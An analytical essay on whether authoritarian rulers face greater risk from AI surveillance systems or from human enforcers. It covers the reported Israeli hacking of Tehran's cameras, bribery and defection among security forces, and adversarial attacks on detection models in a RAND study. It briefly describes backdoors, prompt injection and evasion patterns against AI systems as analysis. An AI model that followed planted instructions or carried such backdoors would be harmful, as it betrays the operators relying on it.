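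Since none of these checks can prove that a model is clean, both Hu and colleagues and Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting what it can do. An agency can block commands not on an approved list and require a person to confirm dangerous actions, which could stop an AI agent from running an attacker's program. As with planted instructions, these limits do less against omissions, because an officer who approves a list of suspects sees only the names the model included.

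## Surveillance cameras turned against the rulers who installed them

Poisoned data and planted instructions make a state's software reach false conclusions, but someone who breaks into a camera network can leave the software working properly and watch the pictures. Such a break-in can endanger the ruler himself as well as his control over the population. On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and anonymous officials have said Tehran's own street cameras helped Israel find him.

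### Tehran's cameras from 2021 to 2026

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, according to the Associated Press investigation *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Footage from the state's systems had leaked by 2021, when an exile group released video of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city and put gigabytes of footage and internal data on Telegram.

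The danger to Iran's leaders became a public issue after the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. During the war, Israel bombed a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council and slightly injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. In September, Mahmoud Nabavian, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that Israel had located the meeting through the city's surveillance network. "All the city cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel," he said, according to Iran International's *Israel can monitor every single move in Iran using traffic cameras* (2025).

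Two months later, a Tehran city councillor, Mehdi Abbasi, asked for security tests on foreign equipment and for more cameras made in Iran, but did not suggest taking any cameras down. Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025) treats his remarks as implicit confirmation of the leak, though he said only that information could go abroad.

Four days before the strike, Mehdi Chamran, the head of the same council, said Israel or the United States was unlikely to see any footage from the city's cameras beyond what state television showed. Iran International's *US, Israel access to city cameras ‘unlikely,’ Tehran city council says* (2026) reports his explanation that the city tested cameras before using them and monitored where the footage went. If the later accounts of the hack are true, a ruler who relied on his assurance would have been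 badly misled.

The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report, cites one anonymous source who said that Iran had meanwhile put up more cameras to watch the crowds during protests in December 2025. Another said that Israel hacked those feeds in real time and used them to identify members of the Basij, a paramilitary force that the regime uses against protesters. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, Israel could reportedly identify its members from traffic cameras, dashboard cameras, number plates and drone footage, even though many had stopped wearing their usual jackets. The cameras thus exposed the regime's human enforcers as well as its leaders.

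### How strong the evidence is

On 2 March, the Financial Times first reported the cameras' role in Khamenei's death, citing two unnamed people. According to its account, reprinted in The News International as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), Israel had for years controlled nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and sent their encrypted pictures to servers in Israel. The AP had two anonymous sources of its own, an intelligence official who knew about the operation and a person briefed on it. Both said Israel had used hacked cameras, but only the second said it had hacked almost all of them. *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence* (Shalev and Diamond, 2026), a CNN report, cites an Israeli official.

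These reports may share some sources. Israeli officials also have a reason to make their intelligence services look formidable, and the prime minister's office did not respond to the AP. But Nabavian, an Iranian politician with no such reason to flatter Israel, had made a similar claim months earlier. His claim makes it more likely that Israel had access to the cameras, but it does not show how much the cameras contributed in February.

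Israel and the United States had plenty of other intelligence. The Financial Times describes the cameras as one of hundreds of sources, including deeply penetrated mobile phone networks. Its two informants said the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026) reports that the CIA gave Israel "high fidelity" intelligence on Khamenei's position, and that the two governments moved a planned night attack to Saturday morning to hit a meeting of Iran's leaders.

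Khamenei also took a risk. He had two bunkers beyond the reach of Israel's bombs and was in neither of them, according to a person interviewed by the Financial Times. The cameras probably made the strike easier to plan, but nothing published shows that it would have failed without them. If the CIA's source was an insider, that person's disloyalty may have done Khamenei more harm than the cameras did.

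### From a hacked feed to a target

Nobody has published how Israel got access to the feeds. The simplest targets are cameras that anyone can open over the internet because their owners never changed the factory password. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told the AP that a scan in 2026 found nearly 2,000 unprotected cameras in Iran. Governments usually keep their cameras on private networks, and Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that Tehran's were on one. Entering such a network is hard, but the cameras inside often have no passwords because the designers assumed no intruder would get in.

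An intelligence service can prepare for the break-in by buying the same camera models and testing them for unknown flaws in its own laboratory. It can also tamper with equipment before delivery. According to the AP, Iran was a relatively easy target because sanctions have left it with older systems, Chinese electronics and pirated copies of Windows.

An intruder then has far more video than he can watch. A network of 300,000 cameras, about the size of Moscow's, records 7.2 million hours a day. Watching all of it would take 45,000 people working eight-hour shifts, if each could watch 20 feeds at once. Older software offered a few dozen preset searches, such as for a face or a number plate. According to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times, newer tools let an officer describe what he is looking for in ordinary words, such as two men passing a bag or a car that keeps driving past the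 same spot. Rotem Abeles, co-founder of a company that sells such a system, says AI has cut this work from days to minutes in the past year.

Some cameras can also compute a digital representation of each face and transmit it with the video, according to Scientific American, so an intruder does not have to compute it. If Tehran's cameras worked this way, a system built to identify dissidents could have given Israel the same data on officials.

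Iran also hacked cameras in Israel, but got limited use from them because it could not process the continuous stream of images, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. It did use cameras in Jerusalem to see what its missiles had hit, which requires much less searching. The comparison suggests that AI made it possible to follow people across a city rather than just see a few useful scenes.

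Israel used the footage to study patterns of movement. The Financial Times account in The News International says that one camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials liked to park near Khamenei's compound. Algorithms added each guard's address, working hours, route to work and usual assignment to a file. Anyone who knows which guards protect a leader can estimate his location from theirs. The report calls these guards loyal and highly trained, but their loyalty did not protect against this method, because they revealed information just by coming to work.

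Under Israeli military doctrine, two senior officers, working independently, had to be highly certain before the strike that the target was there and of who was with him. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, told the AP that seeing a face on a screen helps with that decision. Shalev and Diamond describe an AI system that produced map coordinates from images, intercepted messages and spies' reports, and a team of people who checked its recommendations. On the day of the strike, Israel disrupted about a dozen phone towers so that anyone calling to warn the guards would find the line busy.

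The attacker used AI but never had to fool an Iranian model. Iran's own use of AI added to the danger only indirectly, by giving the state a reason to install more cameras and have them send out data about faces.

AI searches can also fail. During the war in Gaza, Israel could not find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, although it used software to look for his long stride in crowds. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter, and the drone that filmed his last moments did not recognise him behind goggles and a scarf. But Sinwar was in hiding, and a head of state who receives ministers and appears in public would find it hard to hide.

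### The Kremlin's closed network

Russia's security services switched off parts of a special surveillance system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides in response to Khamenei's death, the Financial Times reported on 8 June 2026. Its account, as published in The Irish Times, relies on two unnamed people. Only one of them said that the services turned the system back on after engineers had checked it thoroughly and tried to isolate it from the internet. Putin's spokesman did not respond to the newspaper. Later articles in other outlets repeat this account and so do not confirm it.

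The closed system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow's residents, and the report does not suggest that anyone switched those off. Ksenia Ermoshina, an expert on surveillance and censorship, said in France 24's *Putin's paranoia* (2026) that Russia had about 1.2 million cameras and that a minister had promised 5 million with AI by 2030. She also said the cameras are easy to break into. Some Russians do it for fun, and an artist made cameras at polling stations play the Ukrainian national anthem.

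Sealing the closed network does not protect Putin from surveillance through the public one. His guards and drivers presumably still pass ordinary street cameras on their way to work, and Israel reportedly learned about Khamenei's guards from traffic cameras. A Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin, "are still working and regularly hacked", though he would not say whether Ukraine could analyse the footage on a large scale. To remove the danger, the Kremlin would have to secure cameras across much of the city, take them down or hide the guards' movements.

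Cameras on a closed network can still send live pictures to a control room on that network, although the pictures are harder to share with other agencies or search with outside software. Ermoshina's claim that cameras lose their usefulness when disconnected from the internet, because guards need live pictures, is therefore too strong. Ermoshina also argues that only disconnection makes cameras completely secure, but a single insider can compromise even a sealed system, as the Los Angeles Times article points out. A technician could copy footage to a portable drive or secretly connect a modem, whether for money or out of conviction, so a ruler who replaces thousands of watchers with software still has to trust the people who maintain it.

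Putin may have other reasons for caution. The German broadcaster DW describes reports, based on a document from an unnamed European intelligence agency, that the Kremlin had greatly increased his security because of fears of assassination or a coup. Some observers doubt these reports. If the reports are right, he was guarding against his own officials as well as hackers.

### What Bortnikov said

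The best evidence of what a security chief thinks about these risks is a speech by Alexander Bortnikov, director of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service. He gave it on 26 May 2026 to the heads of security agencies from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states. In *Бортников предостерег коллег по СНГ от использования западных ИИ-технологий*, the Russian news agency Interfax presents the speech as a warning to those countries against Western AI.

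Bortnikov said that dependence on Western platforms left them open to cyberattacks by the intelligence services of NATO countries and their allies. He called the killing of Iran's leaders a clear warning sign, and claimed that the attackers had obtained the leaders' coordinates partly through backdoors in the software of Tehran's video system. He also said there was no guarantee that foreign neural network models proposed for decision-making systems would be transparent, or that fully "digital" mechanisms for running a country would be reliable in a crisis. Kommersant's *Глава ФСБ назвал тревожным сигналом убийство руководства Ирана с помощью видеосистем* gives the same account of his audience and of these last two points.

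Some later reports changed his meaning. The Financial Times wrote that he had cautioned "regional security chiefs" that Russia's own surveillance apparatus had become a vulnerability. Kohanets, in *Kremlin Restricts Putin Private Surveillance System*, an article from a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, also wrote that he called it a liability. Neither Russian report contains any such statement about Russia's cameras. He was warning foreign officials about foreign technology, but a reader could take "regional security chiefs" to mean those of Russia's provinces.

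Bortnikov's speech supports the premise that security chiefs know about adversarial manipulation, because he spoke of planted backdoors and models that a government cannot inspect, not just software that makes mistakes. But he gave no public evidence that Israel had used a backdoor in Tehran rather than an ordinary flaw or a stolen password. He also had a political motive, since Russia wants its neighbours to avoid Western suppliers. A government that shared his worry about foreign models could buy Russian ones or build its own.

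His remark about fully digital government comes closer to the argument that states will keep human enforcers because AI can be manipulated. It implies that a state should keep some other way of running the country in a crisis, which people would presumably have to operate. But the remark is a single sentence, and he does not say whether the crisis would involve an attack or a breakdown. He does not mention police officers in either report.

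### Safer cameras instead of human watchers

Other governments have tried to make cameras harder to hack. India set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for banning Chinese cameras, but it had probably planned the ban before the first reports about Tehran, which came only a month earlier. Israel's cyber directorate warned hundreds of camera owners whom Iran had targeted and urged the public to change passwords and update software. SecurityWeek's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, a fuller copy of the AP investigation, quotes Muhanad Seloom, a security scholar in Qatar, who says there is "alarm all over" the Gulf about street cameras, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who compares fixing the weaknesses to a game of whack-a-mole.

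None of these governments is reported to have brought back human watchers. Doing so would achieve little if the watchers used the same camera feeds, because an intruder could still see everything they saw. To prevent this, a ruler would have to take down cameras and rely on patrols and informers, and he could no longer search recorded video for a suspect. He could instead remove or isolate only the cameras closest to himself and leave the rest of the population under surveillance. Russia's reported response resembles this, even if it leaves its leader's guards exposed to cameras elsewhere in the city.

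A leader can also give up technology himself while letting the police keep it. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, had reportedly not used a phone or computer for more than 150 days by August 2026. According to Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026), which relays a report in The Times, American and Israeli intelligence were relying on spies and leakers inside Iran to learn whether he had survived the strike and where he was. Avoiding devices may have made him harder to track, but he would still need people to guard him and carry his messages, and any of them could give him away.

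## How human enforcers fail

A ruler who distrusts his cameras and software has to rely on people, and his opponents have been corrupting people for much longer than they have been manipulating machines. An enforcer can take a bribe, pass secrets to an enemy, refuse an order or join a coup. Enforcers also make honest mistakes, such as passport officers' errors in matching faces. There is better evidence on coups than on bribes and leaks, which stay secret when they succeed.

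### Bribery

A bribed officer sells a decision, such as whether to search a car. If he cared only about money, he would accept a bribe *b* whenever *b* > *qC*, where *q* is the chance that his employer catches him and *C* is what he would then lose in pay, pension and freedom. If *C* were worth $1 million to him, he would accept $10,000 as long as *q* was below 1%. The state can increase *C* with better pay and longer sentences, and *q* with more inspections, but a smuggler can offer more, up to what the cargo is worth. Most officers presumably have a conscience and would refuse anyway, but a smuggler who finds one willing officer can send every car to that officer's lane.

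The frequency of police bribery varies widely between countries. *Law enforcers or law breakers?* (Krönke, Isbell and Kakumba, 2024) draws on 53,444 interviews that the survey network Afrobarometer held in 39 African countries between late 2021 and mid-2023. Among people who had asked the police for help in the previous year, 36% said they had to pay a bribe, give a gift or do a favour to get it. Among those who had met the police in other situations, such as at a checkpoint, 37% said they had to do so to avoid a problem. This share ranged from 1% in Cabo Verde to 70% in Liberia. Such encounters were reported by 40% of all respondents, so roughly one adult in seven bribed the police in this way within a year.

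People reported these illegal payments themselves, so the true rate may be higher. Opinions about the police are a poorer guide than experience. In the 2024/2025 survey round, 68% of South Africans thought most or all police officers were corrupt, according to Afrobarometer's *South Africans see corruption as a national priority*. In the earlier round, 24% of South Africans who had met the police in situations such as checkpoints said they had paid to avoid a problem.

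Much of the bribe-taking by officers is extortion from ordinary citizens, and a ruler may not mind it. Officers who live partly on bribes need less pay and have a reason to want the regime to last. But an officer who regularly takes money to let unlicensed drivers through a checkpoint could also take it to let a wanted man through.

In the United States, known cases of corruption are rare but can be very serious. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the country's borders, has about 64,000 employees. CBP's *Report on Internal Investigations and Employee Accountability* records nine arrests for corruption in fiscal year 2021, about one per 7,000 employees, and three in 2022. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 144 current or former employees arrested or indicted for corruption between 2005 and 2012, of whom 125 had been convicted by October 2012. According to Government Executive's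 *Corruption persists at Customs and Border Protection* (2013), 103 of these cases compromised the agency's mission. CBP also reported "infiltrators" who had sought jobs there for corrupt purposes.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later obtained a longer list from the agency. The group's *Newly Obtained Records* lists 210 employees arrested on corruption charges between 2004 and March 2018. Most were officers in the branch that staffs ports of entry.

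These figures are minimums, because they include only people whom investigators caught. Some corrupt officers work for years before they are caught. KVIA's *10 years in federal prison for former CBP agent* (2026) describes Manuel Perez Jr., an officer at a crossing in El Paso, Texas, who pleaded guilty to bribery and to smuggling conspiracies. According to court records, the cocaine conspiracy ran from November 2019 to February 2025. He also let the same SUV bring migrants into the country four times in less than a year. One migrant had paid his partner $16,000, and another had paid $9,000.

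HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers* describes another bribery scheme, at the Tecate crossing in California. From at least 2021, officer Jesse Clark Garcia told Sinaloa Cartel traffickers when he would be on duty and in which lane. He and a second officer, Diego Bonillo, texted these details in an emoji code. The traffickers drove to the right lane, and Garcia let them in without an inspection for at least $10,000 a vehicle. When he was not assigned to a lane, he used the agency's flexible rules on swapping duties to get into one. When the computer system required a check, he sometimes claimed that a technical fault prevented it.

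Garcia admitted to letting in at least 100 kilograms of fentanyl, along with methamphetamine and cocaine. Bonillo admitted to letting in at least 75 kilograms of fentanyl, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Allowing Drug-Laden Vehicles*. CBP officers processed about 227,000 private vehicles on a typical day in 2022, so a few corrupt decisions would hardly show in the totals.

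### Spies and sellers of official data

A spy inside a security service can copy a secret without anything going missing, so his employer may notice only the consequences. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten people who had been working for the West. Ames received more than $2 million, paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and passed two lie detector tests before his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI, America's domestic security service, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. He regularly searched the FBI's case database for his name and address to find out whether anyone suspected him.

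Both cases are old, but courts and official inquiries have examined them in detail, which is impossible for undetected spies. Lower-ranking staff can leak too. The Washington Times (2018) reports that one of the 15 CBP employees arrested for corruption in 2017 had misused his database access and given the information to foreigners.

In Russia, police officers, clerks and phone company employees look up records for anyone who pays, through a black market known as *probiv*. The customers include fraudsters, private detectives and journalists. Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public and leaked data, used this market to investigate the nerve agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020.

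Bellingcat and its partners bought phone records and passenger lists, some for only a few hundred euros. They looked for people whose flights matched Navalny's and whose phones had been in contact with one another. They found a team from the FSB, the security service Bortnikov heads, that had followed Navalny on more than 30 trips since 2017. The Russian government denied poisoning him. Records it had collected to watch its citizens helped expose its own secret police, as Tehran's cameras reportedly exposed Khamenei's bodyguards.

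Navalny then telephoned several of the men. Some hung up, but one, Konstantin Kudryavtsev, thought he was talking to an aide to the head of Russia's Security Council and discussed the operation for 49 minutes, including where on Navalny's underwear the poison had been. The FSB called the recording a fake. If it is genuine, Kudryavtsev failed much as a language model does in a successful prompt injection, by following instructions from a stranger who sounded like his superior.

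In late 2024, Russia introduced prison sentences of up to ten years for trading in illegally obtained personal data. Harsher punishment makes selling riskier, which probably raises the price, but the underlying problem remains that thousands of modestly paid people need access to the databases to do their jobs.

### Officials who misuse the machines they run

Automated surveillance gives corrupt officials more to sell. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered an online advertisement for data from Moscow's face recognition cameras. She sent a photograph of herself and 16,000 roubles, or about $200, and received a list of where the cameras had recognised her during the previous month. Investigators traced the leak to two police officers. The software had recognised her correctly, but it could not detect that the search was for a paying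 customer. A stalker or an assassin could have sent someone else's photograph.

Officials can also change what a system does to people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China gave citizens a green, yellow or red health code on their phones, and a red code could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings and planned to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts that local officials reportedly kept them from travelling by turning their codes red. The disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later found that this had happened to 1,317 depositors and punished five officials.

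The Henan officials were not working for the regime's opponents and may have thought they were protecting public order. But they harmed their superiors by using a public health system for a local purpose. The affair became a national scandal and gave people a reason to distrust the health codes when Beijing was relying on them.

A border officer described in CBP's report made the system overlook people by entering altered names and number plates that would not raise an alert in the database. Investigators found that he had helped people or goods enter illegally 22 times by changing a digit or a name. He had to deal with each vehicle separately, whereas the officials in Henan could restrict more than a thousand people without leaving their desks. None of these offenders needed to hack the system or deceive a model, because they already had permission to use it.

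### Refusal and defection

Bribery and leaks usually involve a few people. Defection, in which enforcers refuse orders or join the ruler's opponents, can spread through a whole force within days.

An officer who receives an order to fire on a crowd has to guess whether the regime will survive. Suppose he cares only about his own future. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the regime falls, *P* the punishment for refusing if it survives, and *L* how much worse off he will be for having obeyed if it falls. He refuses when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*P*, or equivalently when *p* > *P*/(*P* + *L*). If *P* is four times as large as *L*, he refuses only if he thinks the regime has more than an 80% chance of falling.

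Each time another unit refuses, he becomes more likely to refuse too. The refusal raises *p* because the regime has fewer defenders, and it lowers *P* because fewer loyal people remain to punish him. If *P* falls to twice *L*, the threshold drops from 80% to 67%.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how sensitive such a process can be to small changes. His example can be adapted to an army of 100 units. The first unit refuses orders whatever the others do, the second refuses once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. All 100 end up refusing. If the second unit waits for two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses. A ruler could therefore know the average loyalty of his army quite well and still be unable to predict whether it would obey.

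The best-known peaceful example is from East Germany. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where around 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready to stop them. Some militiamen had not reported for duty. Local officials had no clear order from Berlin and faced a much larger crowd than they expected, so they pulled the forces back. A week later, more than 100,000 people marched. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post within days, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after the 9 October march. The crackdown failed partly because officials didn't order it, rather than because the forces refused to obey, but people across the country learned that the forces might not shoot.

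In July 2024, security forces in Bangladesh obeyed orders to shoot protesters and killed many of them. In August, the army's commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day. The UN human rights office later estimated that up to 1,400 people had died in three weeks. The security forces' earlier obedience had not guaranteed that the army would also shoot.

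The defection of a single army unit brought down Madagascar's president in 2025. Protests over water and power cuts began in September. On 11 October, soldiers of CAPSAT, which handles personnel and logistics, called on the other forces to refuse orders to shoot, and joined the crowds. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and a CAPSAT colonel took power on 14 October. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

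The Syrian army collapsed during a rebel offensive that began on 27 November 2024. The rebels took most of Aleppo within three days and entered Damascus on 8 December. President Bashar al-Assad announced a 50% pay rise for soldiers on 4 December, but many abandoned their posts. His allies could not rescue him either, because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. The army had survived years of poor pay, but now each lost city made the next one seem less worth defending.

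One refusal does not always lead to others. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army corps, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced and later imprisoned him, and his corps took part in the killing that June.

Iran's regime also survived what *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls the largest protests since 1979. According to the article, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime responded with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The article puts the death toll at possibly more than 30,000, but this figure is still very uncertain.

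The model of the self-interested officer may explain why forces like Iran's would keep obeying orders. Someone who has already killed protesters can expect punishment from the next government whether or not he obeys today's order. Refusing gains him little, so *L* is close to zero and the threshold close to 100%. Foreign fighters have different reasons to obey. They are unlikely to have relatives in the crowd, and they have no future in the country if the regime falls. It is unclear how much the militias contributed, and Iran's own forces might have kept obeying without them. But a ruler who fears defection can evidently look for more reliable people before turning to machines.

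### Coups and the price of loyalty

Coups have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
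| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left under the regime's own rules, so it does not mean that two-thirds of all dictators fall to coups. Svolik's insiders include politicians as well as soldiers, so enforcers did not lead all of these coups.

The people closest to a ruler can be the most dangerous to him. In July 2023, the commander of Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and took his place. A month later, the head of Gabon's Republican Guard overthrew President Ali Bongo. Both coups are simple examples of the guardianship dilemma, because each force existed to protect the president it removed.

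Rulers try to reduce this danger by filling the services with people they trust, setting one service against another, or purging commanders, as China's leadership has recently done. These measures tend to make the forces worse at their work. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that a ruler has to organise his services mainly against either a coup or a mass uprising. Against a coup, he wants several rival agencies staffed from a narrow, loyal group. But rival agencies keep information from one another, and officers from a narrow group know little about the rest of the population. The services cannot easily find the organisers of opposition, so they use more violence against more people, which can create new opponents. Greitens supports this with histories of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. In Taiwan, for example, violence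 fell after the government brought its competing agencies together in the 1950s.

*Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), by Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel, describes a related problem. It follows the careers of 4,287 army officers in Argentina, which a military dictatorship ruled from 1976 to 1983. Officers who had ranked low in their class at the military academy were more likely to join the secret police. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that these officers had poor prospects of normal promotion and could improve them by doing brutal work that better-qualified colleagues avoided. The ruler therefore got eager agents but not the most able ones. The study covers only one country, and class rank may be a poor measure of an officer's skill at interrogation or surveillance.

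Rival armed services do not always protect a ruler from coups. Erica De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival services. But creating a new armed force made an attempt more likely in the following year, because soldiers resented the competition. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, partly as a counterweight to the army. In 2019 its leader joined the generals who removed al-Bashir, and in 2023 the group and the army went to war.

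### AI that monitors the enforcers

A ruler could also keep his human enforcers and use AI to watch them. Bribery looks like the easiest failure to reduce this way, because a corrupt officer's decisions leave records. Garcia kept moving into lanes where he was not due to work and reported technical faults that did not exist. Software could compare how often each officer did such things and check whether the same vehicles kept going to the same officer.

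Even simple automation has caught some smuggled goods. Newsday reports that in February 2022 an alert on a suspect vehicle forced a search that a bribed officer could not prevent, and the search uncovered 222 pounds of methamphetamine. But the officer, Leonard George, kept his job, and that June he let in four more vehicles for $17,000 each. A court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Receiving Bribes*.

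Monitoring employees also produces false alarms, but they are easier to handle than those from a search for dissidents. If one in 1,000 of CBP's 64,000 employees were corrupt, a system that flagged 99% of corrupt employees and 1% of honest ones would flag about 63 corrupt employees and 639 honest ones. About one flag in eleven would be correct. CBP received funding for 350 additional internal affairs posts in 2022, and the people in those posts alone could check everyone flagged by reviewing about two files each. They could also examine records of an employee's shifts, database searches and finances, which police do not have readily available for every citizen.

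China has tried something similar on civilian officials. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that an experimental system called Zero Trust had compared officials' records across more than 150 government databases, looking for suspicious property deals and payments. People involved in the project said it had identified 8,721 officials since 2012, but that figure is not an independent measure of accuracy. Most of those officials received only warnings or light punishment. The trial covered about 1% of the country's counties and cities, and several local governments had switched the system off, reportedly because officials were uncomfortable with it. If the report is right, the main obstacle was that the officials being monitored had the power to stop the system.

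Evidence from American police forces on predicting and deterring misconduct is mixed. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016) describes a model built to predict which officers in Charlotte, North Carolina, would have an "adverse event", such as an unjustified use of force. The paper reports that the model found about 12% more of these officers than the force's existing warning system and raised about 32% fewer false alarms. But prediction alone did not prevent misconduct, and the model was not designed to detect bribery or disloyalty. In Washington, DC, David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 officers and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Supervisors could not watch most of the footage. AI could review all of it, which might make officers more careful, but the Washington results are a reason not to assume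 so.

AI could make disobedience harder to hide. The Russian officials who claimed that nobody could have controlled a protest relied on the capital not knowing what had happened, and live video with automatic analysis would weaken that excuse. Monitoring might also reveal which unit was likely to refuse an order first, so that the ruler could replace it before others followed. In Granovetter's example, removing one unit is enough to save the regime.

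It would do much less against open refusal by a whole force. The Bangladeshi generals told the prime minister's office what their soldiers would not do, so the prime minister did not need software to discover it. She had no other force strong enough to make them obey. Assad presumably also knew that his army was retreating.

Constant surveillance would make it harder for coup plotters to talk to one another, but whoever ran it would learn which generals were discontented, who had taken bribes and what could ruin each of them. That person could report this to the ruler or use it to recruit allies. Tokson warns in Lawfare that AI policing can enable corruption and selective enforcement, and the head of a surveillance unit could similarly sell protection to the officers he was supposed to catch. The monitored officers also know how the system works from the inside and have a motive to deceive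 it. Garcia's invented faults and the altered number plates were attempts by enforcers to manipulate the machines that checked them.

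## Comparing the two risks

The harm from enforcers' failures depends on the same five quantities whether the enforcer is a bribed officer or a camera that someone has fooled: the number of failures a year (*λ*), the number of posts each failure affects (*n*), the days the ruler takes to notice it (*D*), the days needed to repair it (*R*), and the harm each failed post does per day (*h*). The expected harm in a year is *λ* × *n* × (*D* + *R*) × *h*.

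This average can mislead. Losing ten posts every year and losing 200 at once every twenty years both average ten posts a year, but a ruler may survive the first for decades and be overthrown by the second.

### People and machines on the five measures

Published failure rates for people and machines are hard to compare because the share of corrupt officers is a rate per person, while the success rate of an attack on a language model is usually a rate per attempt. An attacker who can buy or download a similar model can also practise on it in private as often as he likes. He can't practise a bribe in this way, and an officer who refuses one may report him. A machine that resists most attempts may therefore still be easier to get past than a workforce in which one officer in twenty is corrupt.

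Machines are more likely than people to fail together. Every gate that runs the same software has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one can work on all of them. People fail together only when many of them react to the same thing, such as an order to shoot or news that other units have refused.

Using different kinds of equipment reduces the risk of common-mode failure but does not remove it. A study for the US military by the research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), describes a 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to detect her correctly, although nobody had attacked the car.

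Refusals and coups are obvious, but bribery and spying can go on for years. Evasion is also hard to notice because its only effect is a missing alert. Zhang and colleagues describe the time needed to discover such an attack as "highly variable", depending on luck, statistical warnings and how often people make spot checks. But machines can keep better records than corrupt officers do. Once the police know how an attack works, they can run stored video or documents through corrected software to find out who got past, whereas a bribed officer who waves a car through may leave no record to search.

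Zhang and colleagues estimate that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop and hours to distribute as software, and that training staff in new procedures takes weeks. There are no comparable estimates for human enforcers. A ruler can suspend one bribed officer the same day, but if a whole force refuses orders, he needs another force.

A software repair works only against a known weakness. In one of the RAND tests, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%, and retraining on examples raised it to 56%. Engineers can't retrain a system against a backdoor that nobody has found.

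Failures that arm the ruler's enemies do more harm than failures that let someone through. If a smuggler fools a gate, the ruler still controls the gate the next day. If three of a ruler's ten army units desert, he has seven left, but if they join his opponents, he has seven against three. Most evasion, impersonation and prompt injection resembles the smuggler's trick. System compromise and backdoors can resemble army units changing sides, because an intruder may gain the use of a camera network or an armed robot. A ruler therefore has more to fear from manipulation when a machine carries a weapon or watches his own guards than when it checks passports.

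### Attacks outside the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI were less dangerous than academic research implied. They tested this by attaching printed patterns to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. The patterns were designed with full knowledge of the three detection models. When the researchers added them digitally to images, detection fell almost to zero. In the desert, the printed patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because they no longer showed up clearly on camera. At realistic military distances, a pattern might have to be the size of a football field.

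Simpler methods sometimes worked better than adversarial examples. Speaker-recognition software identified the speaker correctly in 82% of Mandarin recordings. A well-known attack that adds noise too faint for people to hear reduced this to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the attack's designers meant it to fool transcription software. But it supports the study's argument that opponents usually have easier options than adversarial examples.

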